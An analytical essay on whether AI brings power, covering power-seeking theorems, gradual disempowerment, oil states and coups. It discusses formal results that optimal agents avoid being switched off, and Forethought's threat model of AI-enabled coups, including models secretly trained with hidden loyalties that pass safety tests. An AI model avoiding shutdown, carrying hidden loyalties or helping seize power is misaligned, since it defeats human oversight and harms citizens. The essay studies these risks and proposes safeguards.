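Recent protest movements have often failed. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010.

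These failures are consistent with Sharp's theory, since he never promised success and could reply that too few people withdrew their cooperation. But that reply can explain away any failure, just as blaming bad play can. To test the theory, researchers would need to estimate beforehand how much cooperation a particular ruler can do without.

### The dispute over intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument about AI. He starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent.

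Patel concludes that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. AI systems may seek power, but training them to be good at coding and similar work does not reliably give them such authority.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income but strongly correlated with how well countries do. The correlation between countries is weak evidence of causation, since richer countries can also afford the schools and health care that raise test scores. Patel expects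 automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, rather than a single AI system to outthink everyone.

In a comment on Patel's essay, Lucas Klein replies that intelligence can be an important input to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. He asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks matter as well.

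Klein also argues that a single AI system is already a collective, because it can copy itself and its copies can share memories. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. Such a group would be more like an institution than a clever individual, and it would not have to recruit members or win their loyalty. AI systems can already work on one problem in very large numbers, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did.

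But those agents relied on OpenAI's money and computers. A ministry has legal standing as well as a coordinated staff, so banks honour its payments and citizens pay its taxes. Ten thousand copies without that standing could write ten thousand planning applications, but they would still need the officer's signature. If larger groups of agents were better than smaller ones at getting suppliers, customers or officials to change their behaviour, even with no more legal standing, that would support Klein's argument. If larger groups only produced more output, that would support Patel.

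Institutions could also lend AI systems the authority they lack. If an AI system handles planning applications faster and more consistently than people do, the council has a reason to let the officer sign whatever the system recommends. The system then benefits from the public's trust in the council without having to earn it. Patel's automated firms would need a similar transfer of authority, since someone has to put AI systems in charge of the work.

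Adoption alone is weak evidence that an AI system has gained power. A firm whose programmers write far more code with AI may release only a little more software, and a council can take back authority it has lent to a system. It would be stronger evidence if a council wanted to stop using the system but couldn't, or if officials followed its advice even when independent reviewers found it wrong. If councils regularly overruled the system and replaced it without much trouble, that would be evidence that they had kept the power.

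A third reply is that intelligence can create new resources. Baldwin points out that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for them. *Three Notions of "Power"* describes how Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox, 20 years before Edward Jenner popularised the method. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, despite his authority and wealth.

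Jesty's knowledge gave him power-to, but it would have given him power-over only if other people had wanted it and couldn't easily have got it elsewhere. One reader of the essay argues that as intelligence becomes very cheap, useful insights will no longer be scarce, but control of law, taxes and defence will remain crucial. The reader would be right if rivals with similar models could reproduce each discovery within months. An AI discovery that let its owner dictate terms to others for years would count against that view.

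The finance ministry could test some of this by varying whether its AI system's recommendation is official and whether a more capable model writes it. Suppose an unofficial memo from the current model raises the chance that the minister approves a plan by 0.1, so M is 0.1. If official status raises M to 0.3 and the better model makes no difference, the result supports Patel. If the better model raises M even in unofficial memos, capability brings influence without a mandate. If it raises M only when the recommendation is official, the system needs both, and better models will gain influence wherever institutions give them a formal role. The experiment would not measure anything the system achieved outside the ministry, such as an invention that the minister needed.

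### Four questions for any claimed channel

Baldwin argues that power depends on context, and Sharp argues that it depends on cooperation. Their arguments suggest four questions to ask about any way AI is said to bring power. The table applies these questions to three claims.

| Claim | Whom does it influence? | About what? | By which resource? | Who could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous proof gives an AI company power | Mathematicians | Whether a conjecture is true | A proof that anyone can check | Mathematicians who want a proof they can understand |
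| An AI system runs a town's planning | Builders in the town | What they may build | The council's legal authority | The officer, the council and the courts |
| A supplier has power over the ministry that uses its AI system | Finance officials | Price and contract terms | The cost of working without the system | The minister, if another system can do the job |

Results alone can mislead anyone trying to answer these questions. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), Baldwin imagines one country that raises the probability of the outcome it wants from 0.1 to 0.9 but doesn't get it, and another that raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and does. The first country had far more influence, with an M of 0.8 compared with 0.1 for the second.

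The right to refuse is of little use to someone who would lose too much by using it. Baldwin measures dependence by what someone would have to give up to go without a thing, so a smoker who can quit at any time is not an addict. The ministry could test its dependence on its AI system by switching the system off for a week. If the budget is only a few days late, the minister can bargain with the supplier, but if pensions go unpaid, she will probably have to accept the supplier's terms, even if the contract lets her cancel.

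## Formal models of power-seeking and of lost bargaining power

Economic models can quantify dependence like the ministry's, and they show how workers could lose bargaining power if AI systems did their jobs. Separate models from computer science address why an AI system would seek power.

### Why more options are usually worth having

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which makes it a form of power-to. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent behaves optimally if it collects as much reward as possible.

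Suppose a robot stands at a junction. It can switch itself off for good, or enter a corridor that leads to rooms A and B and stay in whichever room it picks. Nobody knows what the robot's goal will be, so each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

A robot that switches itself off collects the reward for being off at every step from then on, which is 1/2 on average. A robot in the corridor can pick the better room, and the higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. With nine rooms, the average would be 9/10. These averages are the robot's power in each position, according to the formula:

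POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the robot can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over all possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes a step later. The formula subtracts R(s) because the robot can't change where it already is, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step. If γ is 0.9 and the robot gets 0.5 per step while switched off, V* is 5. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 1/9 gives 0.5 per step again.

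These values depend on which goals are likely. If most goals favoured being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove their main results by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states, and counting how many arrangements favour each choice. Suppose the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, and gets 3 per step for being off, 1 for room A and 0 for room B. It will switch itself off. But these three rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of them a room gets the 3, so the robot should enter the corridor.

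The theorem covers many other environments. If the long-run options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the two sets don't overlap, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found a stronger result for a small example in which the agent has four states it can stay in, including being off. Avoiding the off state is optimal for at least three-quarters of the permutations. In the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states, they think dying immediately may be optimal for only one reward function in a million.

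The proofs assume an agent that always chooses optimally in a finite world whose state it can fully observe. Even then, gaining power is sometimes suboptimal, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which this is true for most reward functions. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* contains a simpler result, from October 2026, that doesn't involve counting goals. If an agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones, the best value it can attain cannot fall, because it can always ignore the new options. In symbols, if the set of available policies Π₁ is contained in Π₂, then

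sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where V(π) is the expected value of following policy π and sup stands for the highest value attainable. The agent's goal and its environment must stay the same, and the old options must not become more expensive. A free increase in computing capacity meets these conditions. A request for more capacity that prompts an audit may not, since the audit could block a plan that was available before. And the best value may not rise at all if the new options are useless.

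All these results concern what an agent would have reason to want, and they don't establish whether it could get it against opposition. In the robot's world, for example, nobody tries to push the robot into the off state or lock the corridor.

### How far the models predict behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. He considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random and which always chooses the option with the highest expected value. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then it is often unclear which position is more powerful.

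Suppose a ministry will adopt one of four budgets, and an AI system can have either a veto or an endorsement. The veto removes one budget and leaves each of the other three with a chance of 1/3. The endorsement raises one budget's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. If the system finds only one budget unacceptable, it should prefer the veto, which guarantees an acceptable result, whereas the endorsement gives a 5/6 chance of one. If it finds only one budget acceptable, it should prefer the endorsement, which gives that budget a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

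Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Dahl ran into a similar problem when he looked for a single scale of power. Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted. Most agents would therefore accept some loss or risk for a good chance of getting such power. The theory predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

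Like Bales, Tarsney allows that one agent can gain power without others losing it. But he thinks power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it no matter what it has to do to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it.

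He also challenges the counting of permutations. Suppose the robot's off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a set of ten connected states in which it harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. The robot now has 12 places to stay, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten-twelfths of the permutations. By the earlier reasoning, most robots would now choose Dreamland. If that is right, adding such states is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible robot would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states an action leads to is weak evidence of whether a robot will take it.

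The second answer seems more plausible, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast, because the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The more modest point, that resources and continued operation help with many long-term goals, still holds. Experiments have to test whether training gives AI systems such goals without corresponding scruples. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the means.

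### When others can do without people's work

People can also lose power without anyone seeking it, if others no longer need their work. Economists study this with a production function, which relates output to the inputs that produce it. A common version is:

Y = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital, which here includes AI systems and robots. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily capital can replace labour. Employers can replace workers fairly easily when σ is above 1, but machines are of little use without people when it is below 1.

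Suppose K and L both start at 1, so output is 1. If employers pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, labour's share of income is 60%, close to its level in the United States for over a century. Now suppose capital per worker rises 100-fold.

If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10. The bracket is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6, and output is 4.6², or about 21. Labour's share is 0.6/4.6, about 13%. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the bracket is 0.004 + 0.6 = 0.604. Output rises only to about 1.7, and labour's share is 0.6/0.604, about 99%.

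| Elasticity | Rise in output | Rise in wages | Labour's share | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 6.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 21-fold | 4.6-fold | 13% | 24% |

The last column comes closest to bargaining power, since Baldwin measures dependence by what someone would have to give up. With an elasticity of 2, a general strike would cut output by 84% before capital grows, but by only 24% afterwards. Workers therefore have far less leverage after capital grows, even though they earn 4.6 times as much.

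Bottlenecks, tasks that machines can't do and that hold up everything else, largely determine which elasticity applies. Suppose a planning application takes an officer ten hours, including one hour visiting the site, and an AI system takes over the other nine at almost no cost. Each officer can now handle ten times as many applications, but the council must hire more officers to go beyond that, so the hour spent on the visit becomes very valuable. If a drone can later do the visit for £5, the council has no reason to pay a person more than that.

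*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified model that shows the same pattern for a whole economy. As the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero, wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that workers' position is secure. The production function above does not produce this collapse, because its weights stay fixed and more capital never lowers wages.

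The law can create bottlenecks too, such as the planning officer's signature, but these last only until the council or parliament changes the rule.

### From lost income to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lose their economic importance, they could also lose their influence over society as a whole. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

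Firms that let AI systems make decisions would outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight. People would stop training for jobs they expected to lose. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers pay for it with their wages, so falling wages would also reduce their influence over what firms produce. In the milder version of the scenario, people remain rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse version, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

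Culture, the second system, has always depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and hold conversations could keep spreading such a belief. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Press coverage and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could make even another company's model behave like it. Sydney shows that a pattern of behavior can spread through AI models, though it did little harm and companies learned to suppress it.

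The third system, the state, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems supplied the revenue and did the work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. The three systems could also weaken one another. For example, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, then use the friendlier laws and public opinion to grow further.

The production function models only the first step, in which workers who can be replaced receive a smaller share of income and have less leverage. The argument that governments would then become unresponsive relies on an analogy with states that depend on oil revenue. No model or historical case yet supports the further claim that losses in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until people could never recover.

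### Governments that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives largely on income from abroad that few of its citizens work to produce. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "intelligence curse" that could make every industry resemble oil extraction, because owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm products and other commodities did not. This fits the theory, since mines need few workers and governments can easily capture the proceeds.

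Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so that fewer people demand a say. It can also spend more on its security forces. Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually help democracy. Ross quotes one critic of the tax explanation, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

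Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that oil makes countries less democratic. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also make them less democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and after 1980 countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The oil producers also became somewhat more democratic, which Haber and Menaldo had taken as evidence against an oil curse,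 but they fell well behind the rest.

Oil seems to have hindered democracy once governments received the money, so the comparison with AI fits a state that relies on AI profits better than one in which private companies keep them. In the second case, the companies might have too much power.

The evidence also mostly concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, which doesn't show that it destroys established democracies. In Ross's earlier list, Norway's fuel exports were about 13% of its GDP, a slightly higher share than Iran's, and Norway remained a democracy. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials. If AI systems replaced them as well, the comparison would understate the danger.

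### Votes, taxes and resistance

The most obvious objection is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes, so a majority who had lost their work could vote to tax the owners of AI systems. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their support.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI advice that they couldn't check. They add that states extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. But even if that need disappeared, a government that wanted to abolish elections would still have to overcome courts, parties and voters. Pensioners, who keep their political rights after they stop working, are an imperfect counterexample because they live in states that still need other people's work.

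States can also tax capital or own it. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a 54% tax on income from capital, paid out to workers, would bring their share back to 60%, as long as owners didn't invest less in response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates for the public.

The tax would restore workers' income but not their bargaining power, since a general strike would still reduce output by only 24%. People would depend on the government that paid them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying more on politics. The history of oil gives their view some support, since oil money harmed democracy when it reached governments.

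Owning capital directly might protect people better if they could withhold its use together. *Superintelligence Strategy* also seeks an arrangement that would give people leverage like workers' ability to withhold their labour. But owners would still depend on the state, because property rights need courts and police to enforce them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People act on what they expect, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Fear of losing their place could lead people to organise, strike or demand new laws long before AI systems could replace them.

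Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect economic competition and corporate lobbying to wear it down. Neither side has modelled the contest between resistance and these pressures, and Jedlička says his historical analogies are mainly heuristic. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Those figures could reveal growing dependence early, but they would not show whether people could still reverse it. Researchers would need cases in which a company or government tried to take decisions back from its AI systems to find that out.

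## Coups: what past attempts show about the need for human cooperation

Attempts to take decisions back from AI systems are still rare, but small groups have tried to take over states hundreds of times. People who stage a coup usually start with weapons, rank and inside knowledge. They still fail about half the time, often because soldiers, officials or workers refuse to go along, as Sharp's theory of obedience would predict.

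### How often coups succeed

The standard list of coup attempts comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which Powell and Thyne have updated since. They define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. When *coups and regimes* used the data in October 2024, they contained 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. That is roughly one attempt per country every 25 years. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the data.

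A success rate of one half probably overstates the chances of a typical group of conspirators. Plotters choose when to act, and the list includes only open attempts, so it leaves out plots that police uncovered or participants abandoned.

Coup attempts led by insiders succeed much more often than those led by outsiders. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, sorted 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017 by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Rank alone does not determine who counts as an insider. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel outside the elite when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952. He was still a colonel when he moved against General Naguib in 1954, but that counts as an insider's coup because he was by then a member of the ruling junta.

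| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

In *Seizing Power* (2014), which covers 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, the political scientist Naunihal Singh similarly found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed. He sorted plotters into generals, the majors and colonels who command fighting units, and everyone from captains down.

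These figures exclude "self-coups", in which a president or prime minister tries to seize more power than the law gives them. Powell and Thyne count only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, and in a self-coup the leader already holds that office. This is a serious gap in the evidence on AI risk, because Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

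### Why officers back the side they expect to win

Singh thinks a coup is closer to what game theorists call a coordination game than to a battle, which the stronger side would win, or an election, which the more popular side would win. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing and therefore acts on beliefs about them. An officer who backs the losing side may be imprisoned or executed, and an army that splits evenly may start a civil war.

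Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They thought about their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that officers' reluctance to sacrifice soldiers to a lost cause also helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

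A simple example shows how the same army can produce opposite results. Suppose there are ten battalions, and a coup wins if at least six join it. A commander who joins a winning coup gets a promotion, worth 1. One who joins a failed coup goes to prison, worth −3. A commander who stays loyal loses nothing if the coup fails, but loses the job, worth −1, if it wins. If p is the chance of success as the commander sees it, joining is better when

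p − 3(1 − p) > −p

which means when p is above 0.6.

If all ten commanders expect the others to join, p is close to 1, so they all join and the coup wins. If they all expect the others to stay loyal, p is close to 0, so nobody joins and the coup fails. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no commander could do better by switching sides alone. The weapons and the commanders' opinions are the same in both cases, so the commanders' expectations determine the outcome.

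This is why plotters so often head for the radio station. Singh argues that what they broadcast matters as much as their control of the station, because other officers care much more about who is winning than about the plotters' grievances. On his account, Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support but failed because its message was garbled.

Generals have the connections and authority to make victory look certain, which would explain their higher success rate. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, suggests a simpler reason, that generals may just command more force. The figures on rank can't distinguish between these explanations.

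Orbach objects that Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology. In July 1944, German officers tried to overthrow Hitler, and both sides assumed the army would not turn against him while he was alive. Once the radio announced that he had survived, even some of the conspirators' supporters deserted them. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers. Some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt.

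The example can account for this objection. A commander who dislikes the plotters might get nothing from being on their winning side, but would still join if, and only if, p were above 0.75. If joining felt as bad as losing the job, it would never be the better choice, however likely the coup was to succeed. Ideology therefore matters most when many officers regard a coup as unthinkable, as Japanese officers did once the emperor had spoken.

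Controlling a broadcaster also helps coup plotters less than it once did. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

### Three failures and a success

In March 1920, the German government ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, sent the brigade into the capital instead, and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Senior generals declined to fire on fellow soldiers, so the government fled, leaving the plotters in military control of the capital.

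But they couldn't govern. Trade unions and Social Democrats called a general strike, which left Berlin without trains, electricity or, in many districts, water. Officials in the ministries ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his authority. Kapp gave up after four days. He had enough soldiers to occupy government buildings, but they could not do the work of the people who normally ran the country.

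The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 were in a much stronger position. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and they confined the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who rallied opposition from the Russian parliament building. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side spread the idea that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey an order to storm the building and called off the attack.

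The Moscow coup attempt is the best case for Singh's theory. The whole high command supported it, so the plotters should have won if, as Sutton argues, generals succeed because they command more force. They lost partly because they believed rumours that their soldiers were reluctant. But the rumours were at least partly true, since some commanders did refuse to take part, and this reluctance also contributed to the defeat.

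In South Korea, the president himself broke the rules. Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Soldiers entered the parliament building, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and all voted to end martial law.

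The soldiers could probably have stopped the Assembly's vote, but many moved slowly and avoided using force. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, and that he did not do it. Yoon gave in before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to act because citizens resisted and soldiers and police did their duty half-heartedly.

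Because the troops hesitated, the members had time to hold the vote, which gave everyone in the chain of command a clear legal reason to stop. If the troops had carried out every order at once, they might have emptied the chamber before anyone could count the votes.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders can also help plotters. In April 1974, captains and majors overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, although coups by officers of those ranks usually fail. When a brigadier loyal to the regime ordered his men to fire on a rebel column in Lisbon, they refused. Crowds filled the streets in support of the rebels, and the prime minister surrendered the same day. Soldiers who obeyed every order might have saved the dictatorship.

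Obedient AI systems would therefore help whoever gave them orders, whether to carry out a coup or to stop one. A government, democratic or not, could use them to defeat rebellious officers, while a president like Yoon could use them against parliament.

### Three ways AI could replace the people who refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy, and describe three ways this could happen.

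The most direct way to remove the need for human cooperation is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. Someone who already commands an army or a government could introduce such systems openly, by arguing that they are cheaper or more effective. These systems would not ignore the leader, as Berlin's officials ignored Kapp, or hold back, as the soldiers in Moscow did.

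Another route is to give AI systems hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to secretly serve him while passing safety tests and appearing to obey its official users. If armed forces and ministries later adopted the model, he would have systems loyal to him inside institutions where he held no post. If the model then helped develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

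The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few people in an AI company or a government might have the only models with superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. Normally, a leader needs thousands of experts for this kind of work, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. With such models, the group could build its advantage for months before acting openly.

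The battalion example shows why a plotter might not have to replace a whole army with robots. Suppose some of the ten battalions consist of robots that follow the plotter's orders. A human commander who has no idea what the other human commanders will do gives each a 50% chance of joining. The table shows the chance that at least six of the other nine battalions will join.

| Robot battalions | Chance that the coup wins, as a human commander sees it |
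|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 6 | 100% |

With three robot battalions, the chance exceeds 60%, the point at which a neutral commander joins. With four, it exceeds 75%, the point at which even a commander who dislikes the plotters joins. The robots have this effect before they fight anyone, by changing what people expect.

If the human commanders firmly expect one another to stay loyal, though, even three or four robot battalions will still lose, so anything that strengthens that expectation, such as a quick vote in parliament, can still defeat the coup. With five, it is no longer an equilibrium for every human commander to refuse, because any one of them could make the coup succeed by joining and would be promoted for it.

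### What would still stand in the way

The example also assumes that whoever wins over the army wins the country, and Kapp's failure shows that this can be wrong. Legitimacy, rival forces, supply and physical control would also remain obstacles, to different degrees.

Legitimacy matters partly because it affects who obeys. The South Korean vote worked because soldiers, officials and the president himself treated it as binding. If AI systems loyal only to the president replaced those soldiers and officials, they could ignore such a vote, which would lose much of its practical force. Foreign banks, trading partners and judges would still decide whether to recognise the new rulers, but this outside pressure may be weakening. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) counted six successful coups and three failed ones within twelve months. It expected no return to Cold War levels, but found that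 the norms against coups that developed after the Cold War had eroded.

Rival forces would be a problem for all three routes. Loyal AI systems in the army do not give a leader control of the navy, the police or a regional government, and allied countries may have forces nearby. Exclusive access would help most against rival forces, provided it brought much better weapons or the ability to disable their computers. Hidden loyalties would help only if every service bought the same model.

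Kapp failed because he lost essential supplies and services. AI officials could keep the ministries open and release money from the central bank, but they would need robots to drive trains or repair power lines. AI systems also need electricity, spare parts and working data centres. A strike by the people who provide these things could hurt an automated government sooner than a conventional one, whose soldiers can carry on for a few days without power. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access would not by themselves solve this problem.

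Plotters also have to hold particular people and places. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that success was more likely when the plotters captured the leader. Capture was less likely where the leader had already set up a separate presidential guard. The link between capture and success may run partly the other way, since plotters who are winning find it easier to make arrests. But the finding fits Turkey, where Erdoğan remained free to speak. Software alone cannot detain a president or occupy a parliament, so a plotter would need either robots that can or people willing to do it.

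| Route | Obstacle it would weaken most | Obstacles it would largely leave |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Refusal by soldiers and officials | Rival forces, supply, recognition abroad |
| Hidden loyalties | Detection before the coup, refusal inside institutions that use the model | Supply, forces that use other models |
| Exclusive access | Reliance on experts, resistance from weaker rivals | Supply, physical control of people and buildings |

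A plotter could combine the routes, and Forethought expects some combinations to be especially dangerous. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to the best models could use them to design loyal military systems. But each route takes preparation that other people might notice. Replacing a civil service takes years, and staff can object before they lose their jobs.

### Objections and replies

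Armed forces buy new equipment slowly and are wary of weapons that act without human approval, so robot battalions may be a long way off. Forethought replies that competition between countries could speed up adoption, because no army wants to face a faster opponent. It adds that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. This is a good reply about the army, but it does not address the electricians, bank clerks and train drivers who defeated Kapp. A plotter would have to replace workers like these or frighten them into working.

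A plotter also has to trust the AI systems. Human conspirators can sound one another out over months, and most have something to lose if the plot is discovered. A model that obeys ordinary commands might still refuse or report an order to arrest members of parliament. The plotter could test a copy in private, but Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in use, and this applies to a plotter's tests too. Someone else might also have already given the system a hidden loyalty.

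This uncertainty would deter cautious people more than reckless ones. *coups and regimes* assumes that nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, since those who fail risk prison, exile or death. Yet about half of coup attempts have failed. A plotter willing to accept even odds with human followers could accept similar odds with AI systems, and would have fewer accomplices who could betray the plan.

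Defenders could use AI too. A system that monitors military orders could alert parliament within seconds when troops start moving towards the capital. Other systems could help officers check whether a message from headquarters is genuine, or let them tell one another that they are staying loyal. This could be decisive in a coordination game, since each commander in the example stays loyal if the others can credibly promise to do the same.

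Whether defenders can use AI to expose a coup depends on who has the better systems. If parliament, the courts and the opposition use models about as good as the plotter's, they might expose a forged announcement of victory within an hour. If the plotter has the only strong model, or the defenders' systems have hidden loyalties to the plotter, the defenders' alerts may be late or false. This defence is therefore strongest against a leader who relies openly on loyal staff, and weakest against one with exclusive access to a strong model.

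### Proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes designing AI systems and the rules around them to replace the check that human soldiers and officials have provided by refusing to join coups. Its central proposal is that AI systems in government and the armed forces should obey the law rather than any one person, and refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order. AI companies would apply the same rule to orders from their own executives and staff.

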